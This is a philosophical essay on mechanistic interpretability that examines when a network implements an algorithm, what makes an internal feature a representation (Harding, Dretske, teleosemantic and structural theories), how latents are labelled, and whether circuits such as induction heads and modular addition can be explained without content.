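New inputs could settle which computation $M^*$ performs. Suppose the circuit gets $D_2$ by counting ones, and we introduce a third kind of item. The circuit has to code every item as 0 or 1, so it will give two of the three kinds the same code and treat them as the same. A system that compares items could carry on as before, as long as it can tell the new kind from the other two. The causal structure over the original inputs could not have shown this difference.

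To choose such tests, a researcher has to know what the inputs and outputs mean, for instance that an amount in Turkish lira is a price. But she doesn't need to assign content to anything inside the network.

### Accepting triviality

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition. Any translation that satisfies it gives us, at least in principle, control over the network in the algorithm's terms. If we only want to explain one fixed set of behaviour, it is hard to see what more a causal view of explanation could require. They are therefore inclined to say that $M^*$ implements $M$, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much.

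We usually want an explanation of a network to help us predict what it will do on new inputs, how it will change with further training, and what it will do on a task that nobody has fully specified. An algorithm helps with this only if the network will handle new cases by the same steps. A translation that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason to expect that. On this view, restricting translations to linear maps is a reasonable guess about which ones will be useful for prediction, and the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

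This makes "the network implements the algorithm" a much weaker statement than it sounds. The promised control over the network is also less impressive if it requires running the algorithm inside the translation. But the weaker statement is acceptable if researchers report which translations they allowed and how far beyond the original inputs the match held. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network takes, because the permissive definition leaves that question unanswered.

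### Letting content choose

The remaining proposal would allow a mapping only if it respects what the system's states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla as philosophers whose work suggests this approach. The proposal recalls Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Under it, $M^*$ would carry out $M$ only if some state of the circuit represented that the second pair matches, however well the interventions agree.

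Only this proposal makes representation a precondition of finding circuits. A restriction to linear maps does not need that precondition, even though researchers call the idea behind it the linear representation hypothesis. They can justify the restriction by what later layers are able to use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reverses the order by defining a network's representations as abstractions of its circuits, with linear maps between each layer's state and the output. A researcher must already have the circuit to apply that definition.

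Whether the proposal is circular depends on where content comes from. Many philosophers hold that an internal state has its content at least partly because of its causal role, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think that the algorithm identifies that role. On that view, a state of $M^*$ could represent "the second pair matches" only because it plays the role of $B_2$ in $M$. We would then be choosing $M$ on the basis of content that we had assigned using $M$. This reasoning is circular, and it would equally support any other algorithm that fits.

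The meanings of the inputs and outputs can't settle which computation a network performs. $M$ and $M^*$ have the same inputs and outputs, and the theorem concerns algorithms that all give the same answers to the same task, so any difference between them must be internal.

A theory that fixed internal content without using the algorithm would avoid the circularity. On one such theory, a state represents whatever training shaped it to track. If training had shaped $D_2$ to track whether the pairs are alike, and had shaped nothing to track the second pair alone, then no state would have the content that $M$ requires. But applying the theory would still require choosing which internal quantities could have content, and splitting the circuit into $D_1$ and $D_2$ already favours one description over the other. So the theory would also need an independent way of dividing up the network.

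Researchers do use judgements about content informally. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue against the gender map partly on the grounds that gender and verb number are unrelated in English, which is a judgement about what the two directions track. Researchers can reasonably use labels this way to decide which results look suspicious. They can also propose an algorithm and a set of contents together and test whether the pair predicts what the network does next. Neither use is circular, but in the second, researchers choose the algorithm by its predictions, and they could make the same predictions from the algorithm without the contents.

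## What would make a feature a representation, and of what?

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. In that sense, every network trivially represents things. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Someone who says that a latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge usually also means that the latent stands in for the bridge in the network's processing and could misrepresent it.

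*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and sorts their concepts into three levels. On the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. A stricter concept requires information that matters to the system's goals, or a format that later processing could use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can use that information easily. The strictest concept requires that the system uses the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because they think different research projects need different ones. But they point out that information alone gives no way to identify errors. Someone wearing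 glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, although the signals from her eyes carry as much information as before.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophers' concept into something that researchers can test. She proposes that a set of activations represents a property if:

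1. the activations carry information about the property;
2. the network uses this information to perform its task;
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks that most theories of representation share in some form, not as a complete definition.

A probe tests for information. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the activation. The information that each carries about the other is

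$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ measures our uncertainty about the property, and $H(Z \mid h)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so the activations must carry at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss in information about the property. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

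Researchers test use by intervening on the activation, but Harding's requirements for the intervention are stricter than those of most experiments. It should make the property less certain without disturbing the other information in the activation, and the output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention must have removed something else.

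"Less certain" is hard to measure because nobody knows in what form the later layers read the property. Harding proposes training many probes as stand-ins for the later layers, perhaps only linear probes no larger than necessary. An intervention removes the property if it makes all these probes less certain. It leaves another property alone if the outputs of the probes for that property stay nearly the same.

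Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct an activation instead of degrading it. Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she shifts the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. A network whose activations carry no information about parts of speech doesn't misrepresent them, because it has no representation of them that could be wrong.

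### Separating rival contents

It is hard to change one property and nothing else. Iterative null-space projection, a popular erasure method, trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. Suppose the direction for grammatical number is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for some aspect of sentence structure is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ extends 1.4 along the structure direction. Erasing number leaves $(0, 1)$, which extends only 0.8 along it. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, we can't tell whether the cause is the loss of information about number or about structure.

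Harding notes that this kind of interference is inevitable when there are more properties than dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that is the normal situation in a language model. The method may also erase too little, because non-linear probes can sometimes still find the property afterwards.

Interchange interventions look safer, but they rest on assumptions about what the activations represent. Swapping activations between two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular should change only number, provided that the second activation represents number correctly and represents everything else in the same way as the first. The inputs can't guarantee either condition, and a researcher studying errors can't assume them. For "waltzes", a swap shows what the model does with an activation from a different sentence, but we want to know what it would have done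 if it had been right about this one.

Gradient-based methods adjust an activation in small steps until a probe's answer changes. Nothing in the standard version protects other properties, but Harding suggests adding a penalty for disturbing them. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the altered one, $g_Z$ and $g_Y$ are probes for the properties $Z$ and $Y$, and $p_Z$ is the answer we want for $Z$, we minimise

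$$\mathcal{L}(h') = \text{CE}\big(p_Z,\, g_Z(h')\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, \text{CE}\big(g_Y(h),\, g_Y(h')\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, and $\lambda_Y$ sets the weight given to preserving $Y$. This helps only with properties that somebody has thought of and trained a probe for. Harding also accepts that two properties may be so correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other. In that case there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

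### The disjunction problem

If a state's content is whatever it correlates with, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers met this difficulty long before interpretability researchers did, and Jerry Fodor called it the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a brain state is active when you see a horse, and also when you see a cow on a dark night. We want to say that the state means "horse" and that the cow caused an error. But the state correlates even better with "horse, or cow at night", so if correlation fixes content, the cow is part of what the state means and there was no error.

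Suppose that, of 1,000 passages, 90 are about the Golden Gate Bridge and 10 are about another bridge, and that a latent is active on exactly these 100. The latent carries about 0.39 bits of information about whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and 0.47 bits about whether it is about either bridge. If we always chose the content about which the latent carries the most information, we would choose "either bridge".

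Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related problem that Fodor also raised. The brain's response to a dog correlates with the dog, the light it reflects, and the image on the retina, so correlation alone doesn't show which of these the response represents. Similarly, the bridge latent in a language model might represent the words "Golden Gate", the topic of the passage, or the steel bridge in California.

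*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, points out that a latent active on horses and on some cows may have one content that the network sometimes applies wrongly. Because the latent looks polysemantic, a researcher might instead conclude that it has two contents or that the dictionary is bad. A method that only measures correlations can't distinguish these cases.

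### What different theories say about a latent

In his informational theory, Fred Dretske tries to solve the problem by appealing to a learning period. On Goldstein and Levinstein's summary in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, that thing is certain. The state's content is the information it carried at the end of learning, so the state can be wrong afterwards. A language model's training has a definite end, unlike most animals' learning. But if the bridge latent was already weakly active on other landmarks by then, the theory gives it a content wide enough to include them, or no content at all.

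*Teleosemantic* theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, base content on function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function, even in a heart that fails to pump. Similarly, a state represents what evolution or learning shaped it to track, and it misrepresents when it is active and that thing is absent. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, we would ask why training kept the direction. If its activity on passages about the bridge improved the model's predictions, and its weak activity on other landmarks did not, the content is the Golden Gate Bridge and the activity on other landmarks is error. If the activity on other landmarks also helped, the content is broader.

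This question is about the history of the network's own direction. The latent has a different history, even when its direction matches one the network uses, because the SAE's training shaped it.

Teleosemantic theories also differ on what counts as an error. Millikan emphasises the processes that use a state, and Neander the processes that produce it. Suppose the latent is active on a passage that describes a replica of the Golden Gate Bridge without revealing that it is a replica. The earlier layers have done what training shaped them to do. Harding notes that followers of Neander's approach usually don't count such cases as misrepresentation, because the fault lies in the environment.

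A standard objection to these theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. The copy would behave just like the original, but on these theories its states would have no content because it has no history of selection. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would gain some by learning from its successes and failures. The analogous network would have weights that someone typed in at random and that happened to match a trained model's. On Shea's view, this network would apparently lack content as long as its weights stayed frozen, unless learning within a single prompt counts, which Harding says is unclear.

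On *structural* theories, which Robert Cummins and others have defended, states represent a domain because the relations among the states mirror relations in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 looks like a good candidate, but its shape alone doesn't determine which point represents Sunday. There are fourteen ways to assign the seven days to equally spaced points on a circle while keeping neighbouring days next to each other. Iwan Williams, who has applied this approach to language models, argues that the system must also exploit the match in a way that explains its success at a task.

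Landau and Keren likewise argue that similarity between two models doesn't show what either of them represents. They are replying to Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that the geometry of models' activation spaces becomes more similar as the models get larger and better, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the similarity disappeared once they controlled for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

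Rosa Cao emphasises how a representation is used. She argues that changing a representation should change what happens downstream in ways that make sense given its content. The steering experiment with the bridge latent fits this well. But in an ordinary run, the later layers use the latent's direction, and they may use it for several things at once. If one attention head uses a direction to predict "San Francisco" and another uses it to predict "fog", the direction might have a different content for each.

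Goldstein and Levinstein go through a similar list of theories and argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of each one. If they are right, language models have representations according to all of these theories, though the theories could still differ on what a particular latent represents. For example, the bridge latent might represent "famous landmark" on Dretske's theory and "Golden Gate Bridge" on Millikan's, and the experiments so far wouldn't show that either was mistaken.

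### Can a next-token predictor be wrong?

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge, which crosses the Thames, opened in 1937", and some internal state of the model tracks the claim about the Thames. The claim is false, but the state helps the model predict the rest of the passage, which may mention London. If the model's function is to predict text, it is unclear why we should call the state an error. In the *Misrepresentation* dialogue, one speaker compares a false statement by a language model to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only because people read it that way. He suggests that the model itself may just be doing a good job of predicting the next token.

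The answer depends partly on the state's content, which is true if it is "this passage places the bridge on the Thames" and false if it is "the bridge crosses the Thames". The objection gives us a reason to prefer the first reading, but it doesn't rule out misrepresentation, because a network can be wrong about the text too. BERT's supposed error about "waltzes" was of this kind, and it is an error even if nothing in the model is about dancing. If a state of Othello-GPT marks a square as empty when the listed moves have filled it, the state is wrong about the game and is likely to make the next prediction worse.

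It is harder to defend the claim that a model's states can be in error about the world beyond the text. One reply is that training may have optimised a direction to be active when horses are present, in which case activity without a horse is an error, whatever caused it. But pre-training rewards predictions of text, whether the text is true or false. Later stages reward other things, such as answers that people rate as helpful, and Harding cites a suggestion by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that these stages give models tasks that do involve the world. A state's function would then depend on which stage of training shaped it. The same direction might have come from pre-training and then acquired a new use, and defenders of the theory would have to explain which use fixes its content.

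A comment on the dialogue suggests looking at later predictions instead. Someone who sees a cow at night may take it for a horse. If she confidently expects to see a horse when she turns on a torch, she was wrong, but if she thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, her state may have meant "horse or cow". We could test a language model the same way with a story about a large animal in a dark field. If a supposed horse latent is active and the model puts nearly all its probability on "neighed", but the next word is "mooed", that counts as an error.

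I think this is the most promising reply, because it judges error by how well the prediction fits the text, which doesn't depend on how people interpret the latent. But a prediction can fail even when the state behind it was right, for example if the story is about a horse that moos. Many states also contribute to every prediction, so the researcher would still need to show that this one caused the failure. Harding's test does this by checking whether correcting the activation improves the output. The test can directly establish only an error about the animal in the story, and showing an error about real horses would take further argument.

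Harding avoids the question of functions by choosing a task and a measure of success, and calling an activation wrong relative to them. Someone interested in truthful answers can then count the Thames state as an error when the model repeats the claim to a user, while someone interested in continuing documents can count it as correct. Yetman objects that this makes representation too local. A map of Toronto helps explain how I get between any two parts of the city, not just how I do on one route. The objection has some force, but one reason to keep the task in view is that, without it, the same state can look true or false depending on what the researcher wants from the model.

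### How latents get their labels

Few researchers apply any of these theories to individual latents. A dictionary can contain millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels from passages that activate each one. To score a label, researchers ask a model to predict from the label alone how active the latent will be on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

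A label can score highly despite exceptions. Suppose that in 1,000 passages a latent is active on all 50 that mention coffee and on 2 that mention coffins. If we count activity as either on or off, the label "coffee" would score 0.98. If no passage in the sample mentioned coffins, it would score 1. So the procedure measures how well a description fits most of the activity, but it does not solve the disjunction problem.

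Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) emphasise in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels of this kind also rest entirely on the inputs, so steering has to confirm them separately. They adopt a definition from Timo Freiesleben (2026), on which part of a model represents a human concept if the part is active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it.

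A latent's inputs and effects can also suggest different labels without either being mistaken. For example, a latent might be active after singular subjects and make singular verbs more likely. Its inputs suggest the label "the subject is singular", while its effects suggest "use a singular verb". Philosophers distinguish states that are supposed to fit the world, like beliefs, from states that the world is supposed to fit, like goals. Yetman restricts his account to the first kind, but this latent could be either or both. The difference affects what counts as an error. If the latent is active after a plural subject, it is false as a description, but as an instruction it may be bad without being false.

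Steering a Claude 3 Sonnet latent labelled "transit infrastructure" shows a milder mismatch. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the best way to get to a shop down the street. It normally recommended walking, but with the latent held at five times its maximum activation, it recommended walking across the bridge. Someone who saw only this effect might have labelled the latent "bridges".

### The coffee latent

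Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat the main results from Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1, an open model, using SAEs that other researchers had trained. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the effects of steering were fragile and varied with the layer, steering strength and context. They also found unusual patterns of activation, and latents with similar themes that were hard to tell apart. The paper takes its title from a latent for coffee that is also active on coffins.

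This latent might represent coffee and misfire on coffins, or its content might be the disjunction "coffee or coffin". It could also represent the four letters that begin both words, since a model that takes tokens as input might well track spelling. Or the SAE may have combined two things that the network keeps apart. Freiesleben's conditions, at least as Ronge and colleagues state them, don't settle which of these is right, because they require the latent to be active on coffee but don't require it to be inactive on everything else.

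We could learn more by testing how later layers use the direction in a passage about a funeral. If it makes words such as "mug" and "espresso" more likely there, and removing it improves the model's predictions, that is good evidence for an error about coffee. If later layers use it to help complete words that begin with those letters, the spelling hypothesis becomes more plausible. If removing it makes no difference in the funeral passage but does in a passage about breakfast, later layers may not be using the stray activity, and it would be odd to say that the network had mistaken the coffin for coffee.

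These tests would narrow down the content considerably, but each can be described in purely causal terms. The word "error" adds the claim that only one of the two, activity on coffee or activity on coffins, is what the latent is for.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

A recent project at Anthropic labels directions by their effects instead of their inputs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin by asking how a small change to an activation would change the model's final state, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the answer over a thousand prompts:

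$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. Multiplying by the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. For any activation, this *Jacobian lens* ranks the tokens that the activation would, on average across contexts, dispose the model to output. The averaging is supposed to separate a general disposition to mention something from how the model uses it in one particular prompt.

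The lens can show words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting. With other prompts, it showed words about a bug in some code or the biological function of a protein given only as a sequence.

The researchers call the set of activations they can build from a few of these directions the *J-space*. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, we become aware of information when many brain processes can read it from a shared store. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

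The evidence for use is strong by Harding's standards. In one experiment, the team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same contexts without any interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. This is hard to explain unless the model's reports and its other behaviour depend on some of the same internal states.

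It is still unclear whether those states represent honesty. The lens words are labels derived from outputs, so they have the opposite weakness to SAE labels and need to be checked against inputs. The protein example partly passes this check, since the word fits a fact about the sequence. For "honest", we would also want to know whether the direction is active when honesty is at issue and inactive when the model is merely about to discuss a book with the word in its title. The training provides part of the history that a teleosemantic theory requires, but it directly rewarded stating principles, so the function it gave those states could be to prepare the model to say certain words.

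The interventions don't isolate a single content either. To exchange two lens words, the researchers swap an activation's coordinates along the words' directions and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. But the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and swapping two words will generally shift the scores of some others. Harding found the same interference in erasure methods, and her remedy of checking probes for rival contents would apply here too.

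Misrepresentation would be easiest to test in the safety examples. In one, the lens words showed that the model had flagged suspicious search results as a *prompt injection*, an attempt to hide instructions in text that a model reads. A researcher could collect harmless search results for which the same words appear, suppress the directions for those words, and check whether the model then uses the results better. If it did, and its other information stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the original state had wrongly represented the results as an attack. A single word on a list is much weaker evidence, because a disposition to say "injection" isn't true or false. The method also only covers contents with one-token names, although the team describes extensions to longer phrases.

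### Yetman's argument that language models have representations

Yetman doesn't think the definition of representation should include the possibility of error. On his account, a state represents a thing if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. He claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient.

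Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition because he doubts that misrepresentation explains failure. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the motorways will do fine if she stays on them. Complete accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. But Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the second map does misrepresent the side streets. Yetman's conditions may well pick out states that can be wrong, but they don't tell us when one is wrong.

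To show that language models meet his conditions, he argues against the main alternative he sees, that they work like enormous look-up tables of stored responses. A table can't answer questions that aren't in it, so he looks for successes on inputs that a model can't have memorised. One comes from the original Othello-GPT study, in which Li and colleagues retrained the network on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. On ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal, compared with 99.99 per cent for the network trained on the full data.

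His other example is a colour experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). They gave a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have seen these pairs in training, yet it scored 36 per cent. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored only 13 per cent. Memorised pairs wouldn't explain why the model did as well after the rotation, though a model that succeeds on about a third of the cases hasn't mastered colour.

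One reply is that the table might be approximate. A translation system that groups words by their letter pairs could put the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it correctly as *chaton*. Yetman answers that the categories in such a system are themselves learned representations of the input. That may be right on his definition, but the definition then excludes very little. If any learned way of grouping inputs counts as a representation once the system relies on it, the definition rules out only the view that language models retrieve exact matches.

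Yetman's argument therefore has less force against the causal reading. Someone who prefers that reading can agree that Othello-GPT generalises, that it does so using internal states that track the board, and that changing those states changes its moves in systematic ways. She only denies that this gives her reason to add that the states are about the board. Yetman would say that she has described a representation without using the word, since cognitive scientists use it to mean a map-like state that guides behaviour across many situations. He leaves open what such states represent, so his conclusion would hold whether Othello-GPT represented a board with discs or only patterns in lists of moves.

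## Can a circuit be explained without saying what its parts represent?

Yetman's opponent accepts what the Othello-GPT experiments found but won't add that the network's states are about a board. We can test whether she loses any explanations or predictions by removing the labels from the parts of circuits that researchers understand well. Researchers might need claims about content to find a circuit, to explain it, or to describe it to others, and needing them for one of these purposes doesn't mean needing them for the rest.

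### What content is supposed to add

Williams and colleagues hold that anyone who explains a network by its features is already explaining it by its representations. They argue that what the parts of a network represent makes sense of how those parts causally interact. In the Kobe Bryant example, the step from a California latent to "Sacramento" is intelligible because Sacramento is the capital of California. If we described the same step only as one numbered direction activating another, we would know that it happens but not why it makes sense.

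Williams and colleagues also describe the field as a search for *mechanistic explanations*. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. We can explain how a heart pumps by describing how its chambers, valves and muscles act on one another, and none of these parts has to represent anything. Someone who thinks this kind of explanation is enough can explain a circuit the same way, by describing how its parts act on one another.

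In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must say what it does as a representation that it wouldn't do as an ordinary cause. He calls this the *job description challenge*. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many supposed representations in brains and neural networks are reliable causal relays like the firing pin. He is more sympathetic to maps and models, because a system can use the relations between a map's parts in place of the relations between places.

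Frances Egan, another philosopher of cognitive science, agrees that scientists assign contents but denies that those contents provide the explanation. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which one stage blurs the image and then computes how sharply its brightness changes. She takes this mathematical function to be the core of the explanation. In our surroundings, the results usually correspond to the edges of objects, but the mechanism would compute the same function even if they corresponded to something else. For Egan, "edge detector" is therefore a *gloss* that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand. She developed the view over several decades and defends it at length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

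A more ambitious defence of content starts from the success of neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt an argument that Hilary Putnam made about science. Theories that mention electrons make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so electrons are probably real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks' accurate predictions on new data would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to things in the data and in the world behind it. They apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations, arguing that if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it probably matches the computation the network performs.

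Their standard for a good explanation doesn't mention content, though. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations, and one can check this with every label removed. They also don't count explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", as mechanistic interpretability. If content depends on function, as teleosemantic theories hold, this seems to exclude part of what it means for a state to represent something.

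### Induction heads

An induction head helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" receives information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head attends to the position of "sat", because the information copied there matches the current token, and raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

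In simplified form, if $x_i$ is the current token and $e(x)$ is the vector for token $x$, the later head's attention to an earlier position $j$ depends on

$$s_{ij} = e(x_i)^\top M\, e(x_{j-1})$$

where $M$ is a matrix built from the two heads' weights. It makes $s_{ij}$ large when $x_{j-1}$ is the same token as $x_i$. The head then copies $x_j$.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. On the second pass, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's score. The test deliberately uses meaningless text, and it also excludes memorised phrases, because the rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training.

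We can now drop the label "induction", which is only an analogy with inductive reasoning, and replace "information about the previous token" with "a vector that depends on the previous token". The explanation still shows why the network continues the pattern. It also shows why the heads appear in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one, since the later head needs the earlier head's output. And it still predicts the results of new interventions. For example, if we replace the vector that depends on "cat" at the position of "sat" with the one "dog" would have produced, a later "dog" should make the network more likely to predict "sat".

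It would be natural to describe that intervention as making the position misrepresent which token came before it, but this description leads to the same prediction. A lock also works by matching the shape of a key to the positions of its pins, and we can explain why the wrong key fails without supposing that the pins represent the right one. The explanation of the copying circuit therefore doesn't need representational content. It refers to tokens and positions, but these are the network's inputs.

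The case is less clear for large models, where Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also complete patterns approximately, so that after a pair A\*, B\*, a token A that resembles A\* makes a token B that resembles B\* more likely. They propose that circuits like this account for most *in-context learning*, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. The causal evidence is strong for small attention-only models, but for large models the claim that these circuits account for most in-context learning rests on correlations.

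To explain the approximate version, a researcher has to specify which tokens the head treats as similar. The researcher could compute this for every pair from the vectors and $M$. But if the head treats a French word as similar to its English translation, "words with the same meaning" summarises a very long list of pairs and suggests how the head will treat pairs not yet checked.

### Modular addition

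*Modular addition* is addition on a clock face. With 113 hours on the clock, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

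The network had learned to add by combining rotations. For a few whole numbers $k$, it turns each input $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Call this angle $\theta$ for the first input and $\psi$ for the second, so that $\theta + \psi = w_k(a+b)$. The attention and MLP layers then compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using two rules from school trigonometry:

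$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos(\theta+\psi) &= \cos\theta\,\cos\psi - \sin\theta\,\sin\psi\\
\sin(\theta+\psi) &= \sin\theta\,\cos\psi + \cos\theta\,\sin\psi
\end{aligned}
$$

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

with a positive weight $\alpha_k$ for each $k$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The network uses five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because one isn't enough. For 60 + 70, $k = 14$ alone gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer, 25, a score of 0.998. But $k = 35$ gives 25 a score of −0.99. If all five values have equal weight, the scores add up to 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

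Nanda and colleagues checked each step. The matrix from the MLP's neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each $k$, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Along these directions, the predicted cosines and sines of $a+b$ explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations. Replacing the network's output scores with the formula's slightly improved its predictions on unseen sums, cutting the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it a little.

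Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the circuit as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. Nanda and colleagues likewise write that certain directions "represent" $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. But they measured that the activation along each direction is nearly proportional to the function, and we can report that without calling it representation. The activations deviate slightly from the predicted values, and we could call this either a misrepresentation of the cosine or an approximation error without changing the rest of the explanation.

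The circuit can be described without calling its inputs numbers. The inputs are 113 tokens, and the network assigns each a position on five circles, one for each frequency. On each circle, the circuit adds the angles of the two input tokens, and it gives the highest score to the token whose positions best match the results. This description still predicts the answer to every unseen sum and the effect of removing any frequency. Nanda and colleagues also used it to track training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed gradually before accuracy on the unseen sums jumped, so the circuit had been forming for some time. Accuracy jumped when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

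If we also removed the mathematics, we would lose the explanation. A table of activations could replace the cosines and cover every case, but it wouldn't show why the right token gets the highest logit. This supports Egan's view that the mathematical function is essential, while what the states are about in the world is a gloss.

We can't even tell from the circuit alone whether the tokens stand for the numbers we would expect. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so we can multiply two of them modulo 113 by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 27 is $3^3$, and their product leaves the same remainder as $3^5$, which is 17. A circuit that adds angles in steps of 1/112 of a turn can add on a clock with 112 hours or multiply modulo 113 (leaving out zero). The only difference is which token goes with which angle. An angle of five steps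 stands for 5 when the circuit adds and 17 when it multiplies. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which trains networks on both kinds of task, also notes that multiplication has the same underlying frequency structure.

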